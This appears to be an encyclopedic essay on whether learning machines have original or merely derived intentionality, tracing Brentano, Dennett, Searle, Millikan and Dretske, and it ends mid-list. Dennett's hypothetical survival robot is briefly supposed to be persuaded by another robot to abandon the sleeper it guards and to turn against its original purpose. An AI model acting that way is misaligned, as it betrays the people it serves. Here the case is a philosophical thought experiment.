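# Derived intentionality in learning systems

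## What are original and derived intentionality?

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that the museum closes at five is about the museum, and so is the sign on its door. Many philosophers see a deep difference between the two. The sign's aboutness is *derived* because it depends on the purposes or interpretation of something else, in this case the people who put the sign up and read it. The belief seems to be about the museum without anyone reading or using it, and philosophers call this kind of aboutness *original*, or sometimes *intrinsic*.

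Learning machines are hard to place in this division. Engineers build them and people use them, much as people use signs. But most of what goes on inside them develops as they learn from examples or from the results of their own actions, without an engineer specifying it. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting states are about things in their own right, and whether a machine that has them believes or wants anything.

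### Aboutness and its oddities

Medieval philosophers coined the term "intentionality" from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at something, and the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century. According to Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987), Brentano claimed that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that no physical phenomenon does. Some later writers concluded that the mind cannot be the brain, a conclusion that remains in dispute.

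The word "intentionality" misleads English speakers because, in everyday use, doing something intentionally means doing it on purpose. In the philosophical sense, the intention to buy milk is an intentional state, but so are the belief that there is none left and the fear that the shop has shut. Dennett (1971) capitalized the philosophical term in *Intentional Systems* to distinguish the two senses.

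Aboutness is hard to explain because it does not behave like an ordinary relation. Nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist, but a child can believe in Santa Claus, and a man can want a two-ton diamond even if none exists. Dennett and Haugeland point out that the man cannot be wanting an idea in his mind, since he already has the idea. Aboutness also depends on how the object is described. If Jones is the local strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the strangler, but a neighbor who believes that Jones is harmless need not believe that the strangler is harmless.

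In 1957 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm tried to turn this last oddity into a test. He proposed that a sentence reports something mental if replacing one name with another name for the same thing can turn the sentence from true to false. John may believe that Margaret Thatcher lost office without believing that Britain's first female prime minister did. But Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, explains that the test also picks out sentences about necessity, which have nothing to do with minds. Nine is necessarily greater than seven, but the number of planets, which astronomers long counted as nine, is not, because there could have been fewer. Chisholm later came to think the test was inadequate. Grammar therefore can't distinguish states that are about something from those that are not. That requires a theory of how a state comes to be about anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's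 *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the task of providing one Brentano's problem. Philosophers use the term *content* for what a state is about and how it represents that thing as being.

### Borrowed meaning

It seems easy to explain how writing gets its meaning. A line of ink is about Napoleon because it is a sentence in a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate them. Pictures, charts and films seem to get their meaning the same way. If so, all meaning comes from minds, and the remaining problem is to explain how minds get theirs.

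Dennett and Haugeland classify computers using an example that they credit to Haugeland. A printed encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because it is a device for readers. Suppose someone loads the text into a computer and turns the index into a system that answers typed questions. A naive user might think a person was replying, but the meaning still comes from people's use of the system as a tool. Its builders gave it the only goal that anyone could credit it with, which is to answer correctly.

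A chess program seems a step further from the book. Its goal is to beat its user, perhaps by concealing what it "knows". Some of its internal states represent the current position, and some of its processes examine possible continuations. Still, the argument goes, its intentionality is as derived as the encyclopedia's, because programmers gave it the goal of winning and it remains somebody's toy.

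Dennett and Haugeland rightly remark that this is a persuasive theme and not really an argument. The example makes it plausible that fluent answers and an assigned goal are not enough for original intentionality, but it gives no reason to rule out that something else would be enough. Neither the question-answering system nor the chess program, as they describe them, learns anything.

Some years earlier, Haugeland (1981) had raised the matter in *Semantic engines*, an introduction to the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. He considered what a machine might lack even if it behaved exactly like an intelligent being, and one of his candidates was original intentionality. On this suggestion, a computer's symbols are like smoke signals or writing, with a meaning that is "borrowed, hence derivative". But he was not convinced that machines would always lack original intentionality. He supposed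 that it must depend on a thing's structure and dispositions in relation to its surroundings. A book does nothing about the claims printed in it, which is one reason for crediting those claims to its author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and change them when it met with counter-evidence, and Haugeland thought it would then be hard to deny that the opinions were the robot's own. Changing opinions in response to evidence is already a form of learning.

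Even if people give a machine's symbols their meaning, the machine's output limits which meanings fit. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings of digits and arithmetic signs, one of which is "= 5 = 1 ÷". Read in the usual way, this is gibberish. But there are over a trillion ways to reassign the machine's fifteen symbols, and on one of them "=" stands for one, "5" for plus, "1" for equals and "÷" for two. The string then reads 1 + 1 = 2, and the rest of his sample also comes out true. Someone who finds that reading has discovered something about the machine. McCarthy (1986), a computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence, made a similar point about codes in a letter to Dennett. A cryptogram that is long compared with its key almost never has two sensible solutions, and McCarthy expected any reasonably elaborate robot to admit only one interpretation in terms of beliefs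 and goals. This limit does not make the meaning original, because the symbols could have only one reading that fits and still mean something only because somebody reads them.

In the same letter, McCarthy wrote that he had not heard the phrase "derived intentionality" before and asked Dennett who originated it. The file is dated 24 December 1986 and ends in loose notes, so it may be only a draft. Haugeland's essay had contrasted original with derivative meaning five years earlier, and according to Allen, Dennett had argued as early as 1969 that the intentionality of computers is derived. It remains unclear who first used the exact phrase.

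The American philosopher John Searle adds a category that the encyclopedia example leaves out, *as-if* intentionality. *Intentionality and Perception* (Jafarov, 2019) sets out the contrast between sentences about thirst on which his scheme rests. A person who truthfully says "I am thirsty" reports a state with original intentionality, a desire to drink. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" literally means that the speaker is very thirsty, but it owes that meaning to the people who speak French. Someone who says that the lawn is thirsty is using a metaphor for the way dry ground soaks up water, since the lawn has no intentionality and only behaves as if it did. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle also holds that a program, being purely formal, cannot by itself supply mental content.

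As-if intentionality is easy to confuse with derived intentionality, and the difference matters for machines. Derived intentionality is real aboutness that comes from an outside source, whereas a thing with only as-if intentionality is not about anything. Both labels can apply to the same chess computer. The words "White to move" on its screen have derived intentionality, like any English sentence. If a spectator says the program is desperate to save its queen, Searle would presumably consider the remark a metaphor, like saying that a lawn is thirsty.

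### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In a 1971 paper, Dennett asked how a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. He distinguished three methods, which he called stances.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts a system's behavior from the actual state of its hardware and the laws of nature. In principle, this would predict the computer's move if anyone could trace the effects of the electrical input all the way to the printed reply, but in practice there are far too many variables. People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns that only this method can predict, such as a computer failing to respond because there is flood water in it.

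The *design stance* predicts what a system will do from what its parts are for, without considering the hardware. A player who knows the program can predict the computer's move by following the instructions, provided that nothing malfunctions. Anyone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven is also relying on its design, usually without knowing what is inside it.

Dennett thought that the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which the player treats the computer as a rational agent, credits it with certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and certain information (where the pieces stand, perhaps also that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead), and works out the most reasonable move given those goals and that information. Such predictions fail wherever the program has a weakness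 or the player is not good enough at chess to find the best move, but they come true often enough to be useful.

Dennett says it is a small step from "information" and "goals" to "beliefs" and "desires". He argues that a man who owns the *Britannica* but knows no English possesses the information in it in a sense, but that the computer must possess its information about the board in some stronger sense, because it uses that information to select a move. To Dennett, this already looks like an analogue of belief.

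However, he defined an intentional system only as one whose behavior somebody can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. This definition leaves open whether the system *really* has them. The player can call them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots" and arrive at the same move either way.

Searle thinks that this leads to absurdity. He argues that everything in the universe behaves with some regularity, and so behaves as if it were following a rule or carrying out a plan. A philosopher who refuses to separate intrinsic from as-if intentionality would then have to attribute minds to everything. Dennett has an answer, which Jafarov considers sufficient on Dennett's own terms. One could describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wanting to stay there, but physics already explains why the lectern stays where it is, and the talk of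 belief adds no predictive power. With a chess computer, the talk of belief allows predictions that no other manageable method can provide. Dennett seems right that the intentional stance is not useful everywhere. Yet a method can predict the computer's behavior well without explaining where the content of its states comes from, and in 1971 Dennett did not address that question. He later rejected the idea of original intentionality.

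### How a state can be wrong

Maps and beliefs can be wrong. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a state represents things as they are not. A theory of content has to explain how this is possible, which is harder than it seems.

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move across its field of view. In a pond these are usually flies, but if an experimenter tosses a lead pellet past, the frog snaps at that too and swallows it. It is natural to call this a mistake, because the frog's eye sent its brain a signal that means "fly" and there was no fly. But why does the signal mean "fly"?

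The frog's signal reliably correlates with flies, as smoke does with fire. Philosophers call this *indication*, and indication by itself cannot be false. The pellet sets off the signal as dependably as a fly does. If the signal means whatever reliably sets it off, then it means "fly or pellet", and it was accurate even when the frog swallowed lead. The meaning must also include anything else that fools the frog, until the signal means something like "small dark moving spot" and is never wrong.

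This is the *disjunction problem*, named after the logician's term for an "or" statement. Suppose that both As and Bs reliably cause an internal state S. A theory on which S means whatever reliably causes it will give S the content "A or B", so S will always be correct. To allow for error, the theory needs some further fact that connects S with As but not with Bs.

With derived intentionality, the fact that fixes what a signal means is easy to find. If a gardener buys an electronic fly detector and it goes off at a pellet, the detector is in error because the gardener wanted it to detect flies. A frog's signal has no buyer whose purpose could fix its meaning. A popular proposal is that the signal still has a function, because frogs that had it caught flies and left more offspring, and that this function fixes what the signal is supposed to mean. This proposal makes content depend on history,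 and a machine that learns has a history too. It is a separate question whether any such history can settle that a signal means "fly" rather than "food" or "small dark thing in a pond", because frogs that caught one generally caught the others.

Philosophers do not agree that anyone has solved the problem. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher describes a conversation with three colleagues who had ties to Rutgers University, a center of this research. They told him it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had ever solved it, and they considered him hopelessly naive for thinking that the main theories had made important progress.

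### How a machine learns

The learning machines in this debate are mostly artificial neural networks. A network consists of many connected units that each do simple arithmetic. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights typically start at random values, so the network's first outputs are useless. Training changes the weights step by step, in response to some measure of how well the network has done. Engineers choose the rule for these changes but not the final values of the weights, and often they cannot tell what a given weight contributes.

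A toy version of the frog's eye has two inputs, one for darkness and one for movement, and a single output that should be 1 when there is a fly. Its weights start at 0.2 and 0.1. When a fly passes, both inputs are 1 and the output is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is 0.7 too low. A simple rule multiplies this error by the input on each connection and adds a small fraction of the result, say a tenth, to that connection's weight. Both weights go up by 0.07, to 0.27 and 0.17, so the same fly would now produce 0.44. After many such corrections, the output comes close to 1. Large networks have many layers and can have billions of weights or more. They need a more elaborate calculation to find each weight's share of the error, but they learn by the same kind of small adjustment.

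The toy network also has the same problem as the frog. A pellet is dark and moves, so the network produces the same output for it as for a fly, both before and after training.

The toy learns by *supervised learning*, in which the system receives the correct output for each input and training reduces the gap between that output and its own. People often supply the correct outputs by labeling examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a reward (a number that scores the result) instead of a correct output, and training changes the weights so that it gains more reward over time. A chess program could learn either way. Supervised training would use positions paired with the moves that strong players made in them. In reinforcement learning, the program might play whole games and receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and training would make the moves from its won games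 more probable. A single reward at the end doesn't show which of forty moves won the game, so the program needs a great many games to distinguish the good moves. People influence reinforcement learning too, by deciding what earns the reward.

People often say that such systems learn from experience. *Experience* here means the inputs and feedback that change a system, and does not imply consciousness. The toy network has experience of flies simply because flies have altered its weights.

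One question about these machines is whether learning can give a state content of its own, which does not depend on what designers or users take the state to mean. Another is whether having such content would make the state a belief. The two are easy to confuse, but answering one does not settle the other. The frog's signal could be about flies in its own right without the frog having a belief about them. A chess player can also ascribe beliefs to a computer without asking whether its states have any content beyond what its makers gave them.

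## Why does Dennett say that all intentionality is derived?

In 1985, Dennett was discussing a draft chapter by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor about how mental states can misrepresent. Dennett suggested starting with a simple error, a vending machine that accepts a metal slug instead of a coin. Fodor immediately replied that the case was irrelevant because a vending machine has only derived intentionality. Dennett had assumed that Fodor shared his doubts about original intentionality, and the reply convinced him that he had found a disagreement across the whole field. His 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* starts from the vending machine.

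In 1969 Dennett claimed only that the intentionality of computers is derived, but in the 1987 essay he makes the same claim about people. He argues that their thoughts get their intentionality from natural selection, much as a machine's states get theirs from engineers and owners.

### The coin detector

An American soft-drink machine contains a device that checks coins. When the device accepts a coin, it goes into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and it is natural to say that Q means "a US quarter is here now". The device sometimes makes mistakes, rejecting good quarters or accepting slugs. Physics explains its response to a slug as well as its response to a quarter, so physics does not make one response correct and the other an error. According to Dennett, the device is a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because its designers, owners and users want it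 to detect quarters. It has what philosophers call an *assigned function*, a job that somebody gave it.

Now suppose the device ends up in a machine in Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck from the same stock as US quarters. A person can tell the two coins apart by their designs, but a standard vending machine cannot, so the device enters the same physical state for the same objects as before. But its job is now to accept quarter-balboas, and a US quarter that gets through counts as a slug. Dennett renames the state QB, for "a Panamanian quarter-balboa is here now". The state has a different meaning, although nothing inside the device has changed.

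Dennett thinks that what the device's first acceptance in Panama means depends on how the device got there. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is its function from the start, and the first acceptance is a correct case of QB. If it arrived by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing. But somebody may soon notice that the device is useful and put it to work, and from then on its acceptances are cases of QB.

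Dennett thinks the device's ten years of service in America do not make its first acceptance of a coin in Panama a mistaken Q, an error from force of habit. He adds a counter that reads 1,435,792 when the device leaves America and goes up by one when it accepts that coin. The new owner's choice gives the device a new job whether or not anyone remembers to reset the counter. The number on the counter is also as open to interpretation as the state is. It could be a tally of US quarters, or just of disks with a certain size and weight.

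The counter, however, is a very limited memory. It records that something happened but does not affect which coins the device accepts next. The example therefore shows that a record of the past need not determine what a state means, but it does not settle what a state means in a device whose past has changed how it responds.

Fodor could accept all this, since the device is only an artifact. He and Dennett disagree about whether the same is true of people. Dennett adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. In Dennett's version, the planet has schmorses instead of horses. They are a different species that only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell from horses, and the locals call them "horses". A man called Jones, who has been taken there without his knowledge, looks out of a window,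 sees a schmorse, and thinks "a horse". According to Dennett, Fodor, Searle, Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke all believe there is a fact about what Jones is thinking, even if nobody could ever find it out. On their view, he either mistakenly believes that he sees a horse or correctly believes that he sees one of the local animals. Dennett sees no more reason to look for a hidden fact about Jones than for one about the coin detector.

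### A robot that guards a sleeper

People are far more complicated than coin detectors, and perhaps something about that complexity gives them original intentionality. To test this, Dennett imagines a much more capable artifact.

Suppose someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can live that long only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for over four hundred years, and the sleeper cannot count on distant descendants to provide them. One solution is to install the capsule in a place with plenty of sunlight and water, but then it cannot move if somebody decides to build a freeway there. The other is to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move. Dennett points out that plants use the first strategy and animals the second.

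Because the sleeper cannot steer, the robot has to make its own plans for finding energy and avoiding danger. Other people may have built robots for the same purpose, so it may need to compete with those robots for fuel or decide whether an alliance with them is worth the risk. It learns from its errors and sets secondary goals, some of which could take a century and turn out to be foolish. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting the sleeper. To do all this, it would almost certainly have to monitor its internal states and be able to report on them. Dennett thinks its opinions about what those states mean would probably be the best evidence anyone could easily get.

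On the view that Dennett attributes to Fodor and Searle, the robot would still only behave *as if* it were planning and deciding, because it is an artifact. (Dretske was less strict, and thought that learning could give some of the robot's states content of their own.) Dennett then argues that anyone who takes the strict view must say the same about people:

1. However sophisticated an artifact is, it has only derived intentionality, because it owes its states and goals to somebody's purposes.
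2. The robot is an artifact, so it has only derived intentionality, even when it acts against the sleeper's interests.
3. Human beings are also survival machines. Natural selection designed them to preserve genes, which cannot act quickly or knowledgeably on their own behalf.
4. People can pursue goals that do nothing for their genes, but the robot can turn against its original purpose too, so this does not set people apart.
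5. Human intentionality is therefore derived in the same way as the robot's.

The third step comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1976 described living things as survival machines for "selfish" genes. The first comes from Dennett's opponents, which limits what the argument can prove. Someone who is certain that people have original intentionality could reason in the opposite direction and conclude that a good enough robot would have it too. Dennett would then lose his conclusion but keep the parallel between people and robots, which he seems to care about most. The argument is therefore effective against anyone who thinks that being an artifact is enough to rule out original intentionality. It is much weaker against someone who thinks that the coin detector lacks it for some other reason, such as its inability to learn.

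Dennett himself raises an obvious difficulty with the third step. Genes don't want anything. If talk of their interests is only a metaphor, then human intentionality, which is supposed to be real, derives from something that has only as-if intentionality. Dennett answers that the source is natural selection, and that genes merely benefit from it. Selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but it can still favor a feature for one reason and not another. Hearts, for example, spread because they pumped blood, not because they beat rhythmically. Dennett thinks this is enough for us to treat selection as a designer with reasons, and that without such reasons nobody could say what a heart, or a signal in the brain, is for.

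This also lets Dennett answer an argument of Haugeland's. A blog post, *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), quotes Haugeland as comparing derived intentionality to the image in a photocopy, which must ultimately come from something that is not a copy. Dennett agrees that the chain of derivation has to end somewhere. He says that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is that of natural selection, and he thinks it an advantage that the chain ends in a mindless process.

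### What follows about our own thoughts

Dennett draws two consequences that many philosophers dislike. One is that people have no privileged access to what their own thoughts mean. The meaning of the coin detector's state changed when the device moved to Panama, though nothing inside the device changed. If people are artifacts of natural selection, the same could in principle happen to them, and they might not notice. Kripke had discussed whether someone who says "plus" might really mean "quus", a different operation that has given the same answers so far. He was sympathetic to the reply that a person surely knows directly which one he means. Dennett thinks this confidence is what makes original intentionality appealing, and that anyone who accepts that minds are products of natural selection should give it up.

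Dretske and Burge had already given it up, but according to Dennett, they resisted the other consequence, that no deeper fact makes one interpretation right when two fit equally well. His *indeterminacy* thesis is that there is no right answer in such cases, rather than one too well hidden for us to find.

He illustrates this with an imaginary tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows the tribe some acetylene, and they call that "glug" as well. Methane and acetylene are both gaseous hydrocarbons, so the tribe is right if "glug" means gaseous hydrocarbon and wrong if it means methane. The tribe knows no chemistry, and nothing in its past behavior or present dispositions favors either meaning. Once somebody teaches them chemistry, they will have to settle on one, but Dennett thinks that until then there is no fact about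 which one the word means.

A real example is the circuits, found in animals from fish to humans, that respond strongly to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg, who studied how brains are built, asked what could have made such circuits useful before there were church fronts and suspension bridges. He answered that almost the only thing in nature that looks symmetrical in this way is another animal facing the viewer. So the signal seems to mean something like "someone is looking at you". But it could also mean that there is a predator, that there is a predator or a rival or a mate, or only that there is a symmetrical pattern on the retina. Dennett thinks we can support an answer by considering what the circuit normally does for the animal, but he doesn't think this will single out one exact description.

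The glug example is convincing because the tribe has never had occasion to distinguish the two gases. It may be indeterminate whether "glug" means methane or any gaseous hydrocarbon, but the word certainly does not mean a kind of fish. Most of what people think can still be fairly definite even if some meanings are indeterminate between close candidates.

### The 1990 and 1995 versions

Dennett published *The Myth of Original Intentionality* in 1990, but it apparently goes back to a conference in Turin in April 1985, and he described its story of the survival machine as an earlier version of the one in the 1987 essay. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, quotes several passages from it that make much the same argument. In one, Dennett says that signals from the inner ear are about the body's orientation and acceleration only because of the information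 they carry within the body and how that information helps to preserve the body. He sees no need or room for any more absolute kind of intentionality. The example explains the signals' content entirely by the job they do, without mentioning any person or process that meant something by them, so it is not obvious why Dennett calls that kind of content derived.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) returns to the coin detector and the schmorses, and asks why we should assume that the visitor to Twin Earth has a concept of a horse strict enough to exclude schmorses. Nobody would deny that the tables there are tables because they come from another planet. Someone who knows little biology may likewise use "horse" for anything that looks and lives like a horse, in which case schmorses *are* horses. There may be no fact about whether such a person had the strict concept or the loose one.

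To show that this could happen on Earth, Dennett tells a story, which he admits may not be true, about the people of Siam. They had a word, say "kat", for cats, but had only ever seen Siamese cats. When other cats turned up, were those kats too? Putnam replies to this sort of problem that our words refer to natural kinds, whether we know it or not. But a variety is as natural a kind as a species, so this does not settle whether "kat" meant cats or only Siamese cats. Dennett concludes that human meanings are "just as derived" as those of frogs and coin detectors.

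The story makes it plausible that some human words are indeterminate in the same way as the detector's state, but it doesn't show that their content is derived. A thought could be vague between "cat" and "Siamese cat" without getting its content from anyone else.

The 1995 book also takes up the worry that meanings have no effects if they depend on functions. Dretske had insisted that meaning must play a causal role in our mental lives that it never plays in an artifact. Dennett answers with a fable about two black boxes connected by a wire. Box A has two buttons, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing the first button makes the red light flash, and pressing the second makes the green light flash, with about one exception in a billion trials. Each press sends ten thousand bits down the wire, in a different pattern every time. The scientists who study the boxes can trace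 every step by which a given pattern turns on a given light. But they can't find anything that the "red" patterns have in common, and if they alter a pattern even slightly, the amber light nearly always flashes.

The two programmers who built the boxes eventually explain how they work. Each box contains a large database of truths about the world. The first button makes A choose a statement it counts as true and send it as an English sentence with random padding, and the second makes it send a falsehood. B translates the sentence into its own code and checks it against its own database. A red light means that B agrees, green that it disagrees, and amber that it did not receive a proper English sentence. The databases differ slightly, which would explain the rare exceptions.

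The boxes are artifacts, so on the usual view they have only derived intentionality. The scientists still needed the idea that some sentences are true and others false to explain the regularity they had found. The fable is a good reply to anyone who thinks derived meaning is useless for explanation. It doesn't show that meaning causes anything inside the boxes, since the scientists could already explain each flash without it. Dretske and Dennett disagree about whether helping to explain the regularity gives meaning enough of a causal role.

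### Does selection give us functions as designers do?

Nanay accepts for the sake of argument that the intentionality of computers is derived, but he denies that human intentionality is derived in the same sense. He thinks Dennett misunderstands how natural selection works.

Nanay begins with a dispute among philosophers of biology about whether selection can explain why an organism has the traits it has. Elliott Sober argues that it cannot, because selection only eliminates. Suppose that an animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives one of them a useful trait. The other dies, while the one with the trait survives and passes it on to her daughter. Sober would say that the daughter has the trait because the mutation occurred and she inherited it, and that the other's death made no difference. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when its effects accumulate over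 many generations. Nanay also disagrees with Sober, so he only claims that Dennett relies on something controversial. He concedes that Dennett may not need to explain why any particular person has a mind, only why minds are common in the human population. One of Sober's two arguments leaves it possible for selection to explain this. The claim that selection only eliminates is the greater threat to Dennett's position.

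Nanay puts more weight on a different objection. Calling a computer's intentionality derived means more than that its programmer played some part in it. He points out that his shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its color derived. He thinks that an artifact's design is sufficient to explain its function. If someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles, that is its function. For a mass-produced corkscrew, it is enough that somebody designed its type.

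Hearts are harder. Selection favored my ancestors' hearts because they pumped blood. For this to give my heart its function, my heart must be of the same type as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to say what makes them the same type, and argues that each fails:

- **Function.** Perhaps hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood. But function is what Dennett is trying to explain, so this is circular.
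- **Form.** A fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and a badly malformed heart is still a heart.
- **Descent.** Perhaps my heart counts because my genes are copies of my ancestors' genes. But an eagle's wing descends in this way from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, and a wing is not a foreleg. It doesn't help to count only recent ancestors, because the eagle's eyes and the amphibian's eyes *are* of the same type. The difference is that selection went on favoring eyes for the same job, and this brings back function.

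Nanay concludes that design by selection does not determine functions the way design by engineers does, and that the symmetry between minds and machines fails. He adds that this does not show that computers cannot think.

The argument seems to prove too much, since it would count against anyone who thinks that hearts have their functions because of natural selection, not just against Dennett. Dennett can also dispute its claim about artifacts. The coin detector's designers built it to detect US quarters, but in Panama it no longer has that function. He similarly describes someone who tries to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. If he is right about these cases, a designer's intention does not settle an artifact's function either. The corkscrew is then more like the heart than Nanay supposes, although Dennett still needs to explain which ancestors'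 traits are relevant.

### Two meanings of "derived"

Aizawa and Adams (2005), in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, complain that Dennett appears to argue for four claims at once:

1. People do not have original intentionality.
2. Whatever intentionality people do have is derived.
3. The original and the derived kind are not really distinct.
4. Nothing at all has original intentionality.

They argue that he fails to establish any of the four for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile. If there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality, it makes no sense to say that humans have only the derived kind. And if natural selection has original intentionality, as Dennett says it might in some sense, then original intentionality exists even if humans lack it. The 2009 blog post suggests that Dennett doesn't believe in derived intentionality either, and treats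 all such talk as a kind of useful fiction that tracks real patterns. This would fit the third and fourth claims, but then the argument about genes could not literally show that human intentionality is derived.

In a comment on the blog post, Adams says the trouble comes from confusing two ways of being derived. Content is *causally* derived if some process produced the thing that has it. It is *semantically* derived if a symbol means what some mind intended it to mean. Evolution produced the first mind on Earth, but evolution had no thoughts to pass on, and nobody else was there to give that mind's states their meaning. Adams and Aizawa therefore hold that the first mind had only underived content. They also say that Dennett never adequately addresses the "lone thinker", presumably someone who has thoughts with nobody around to interpret them.

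Another comment on the post cites Haugeland, who counted intentionality as derivative only if it comes from the intentionality of something else *with the same content*. The words on a shopping list are derivative in this sense because they get their content from the shopper's thought that she needs milk. The shopper's thought does not come from natural selection in the same way, because natural selection never had a thought about milk.

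Dennett would presumably reply that he never claimed that selection has thoughts, and that a shopping list in the head gets its meaning the same way as one on paper, from its role in a larger scheme of purposes. That may be so, but this is an argument that content depends on function. Aizawa and Adams seem right that "derived" originally meant something else. It referred to someone's purposes or interpretation, and selection has purposes only in an extended sense. Without the word, Dennett still has a substantial claim, that human and machine content both depend on functions and are only as definite as those functions.

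The distinction also applies to learning machines. Engineers cause a neural network to exist and decide how it will learn, but this makes its content causally derived at most. Adams does not rule out building a machine with a mind, but he says its symbols would need to mean something *to the machine* because of its own interactions with its environment.

### How much is left undetermined?

Ruth Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection fixes the functions of mental states, and Dennett relies on her work in the 1987 essay. But she thinks he greatly exaggerates how much selection leaves open. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she traces this to a disagreement about which stance is more basic. Dennett treats the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance, so that finding out what something is for is a matter of interpretation. Millikan thinks the design stance is more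 basic, because when we predict that an animal will act sensibly, we implicitly assume that selection designed it to do so. She compares this to seeing a corner of a piece of paper on which the ink marks match some streets in Stockholm. We could reasonably expect the rest of the paper to match the rest of the city only if we supposed that somebody had drawn a map.

She therefore argues that how definite our mental states are depends on how definite selection has been. She adds that we may never know exactly which features of an ancient environment gave a trait its advantage, but that poor evidence about the past does not make the past itself indeterminate. This is a good objection to Dennett, who tends to conclude that there is no fact about which of two interpretations is right when both are well supported. He needs to show that the facts themselves, and not just the available evidence,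 leave the question open.

Millikan also objects to one of the sources of Dennett's view. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that the meaning of each sentence depends on its links with many others. A translator could therefore change the translations of many sentences together and still fit everything the speakers said equally well. This indeterminacy is *holistic* because it can affect the whole language. Millikan points out that natural selection has no network of beliefs or inferences, so nobody could reinterpret its "purposes" in this way. In her view, any indeterminacy it leaves is local.

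Millikan gives several examples of the local kind. The peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, and a sense organ could similarly compromise between carrying two slightly different kinds of information. The frog's signal is vague because there is probably no principled way to choose between "fly" and "food" as its meaning. It does not mean "shadow crossing the retina", though, because the shadow plays no direct part in how a flick of the tongue leads to more frogs. Millikan is less troubled by changes of function like the coin detector's. Once selection begins to maintain a trait for a new job, its old job does not prevent it from having the new one, and any uncertainty in between is temporary.

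Sometimes a thought is indeterminate because the thinker's mind is working in unusual conditions. Kripke imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who hears that *Londres* is pretty and later moves to an ugly part of London without realizing that it is the same city. Does he believe that London is pretty? Dennett responds that ordinary talk of belief is too idealized for there always to be an answer. Millikan thinks that Pierre's ability to keep track of a city has failed in this one case, so he has two separate thoughts about London. The rest of his thinking need not be affected.

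Dennett says that in degenerate cases, such as when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there is no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. Millikan replies that a realist can agree, as long as there is a fact about which states are indeterminate. Neither of them needs everything that goes on in a head to have a single precise meaning. But Millikan gives good reasons to think that ties are the exception, and Dennett's examples of gases and cats don't show otherwise.

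### Keeping the word "original"

David Beisecker wants to keep much of Dennett's approach but add a notion of original intentionality, which he would use to distinguish grades of mentality. He thinks Dennett was much too dismissive of the idea and that, once properly clarified, it is far less of a myth than Dennett claims.

Dennett's own examples leave room for calling some intentionality original. The coin detector does not interpret its state Q, and it would work equally well if its owners kept changing their minds about what Q means. The survival robot monitors its states and comments on them, and Dennett says that we should take its comments seriously. We could call the robot's intentionality original on those grounds without supposing that there are hidden facts about exactly what it means. Dennett would probably object to any sharp line between the two machines, because he thinks that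 the abilities that separate them develop gradually, but a gradual difference can still be large. On this usage, it would matter little that engineers built the robot, and a natural organism as simple as the coin detector could lack original intentionality.

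## How could learning give a machine content of its own?

The American philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Dennett that the coin detector's state means "quarter" only because people gave the detector the job of detecting quarters. But he thought a state could also get a job without anyone giving it one. If a system learns to use an internal state because of what that state indicates, the state has an *acquired function*, and its content is the system's own. Dretske developed this theory in the 1980s, mainly to explain the beliefs of people and animals. He was less consistent about whether it applies to machines.

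### From indication to belief

The theory starts from indication, a reliable correlation like the one between smoke and fire. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined it strictly, so that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. A fuel gauge's reading carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if the tank can't be empty when the gauge gives that reading.

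Dretske holds that a signal carries the information that something is so only if it makes that thing certain, so a probability of 0.9 isn't enough. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones can't know that it is red, so he sees no reason to say that they have that information. A lower standard also causes trouble when information passes along a chain. If one signal makes a second signal 91 percent probable, and the second makes a fire 91 percent probable, the first may make the fire only about 83 percent probable, so the information would be lost even though each step met the 0.9 standard.

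Dretske argues that a gauge can indicate something even though it could break, because we take some conditions for granted when we ask what it indicates, much as we call a refrigerator empty without counting the dust in it. What a state indicates can also depend on where it is. In an example from Stich's *Building Belief* (1990), a doorbell's ringing in most neighborhoods indicates that someone is at the door, but it would not do so where animals regularly pressed the button.

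Indication can't be false, so Dretske needs something more to explain how a belief can be. He gets there in five steps:

1. An internal state indicates some condition in the system's surroundings.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
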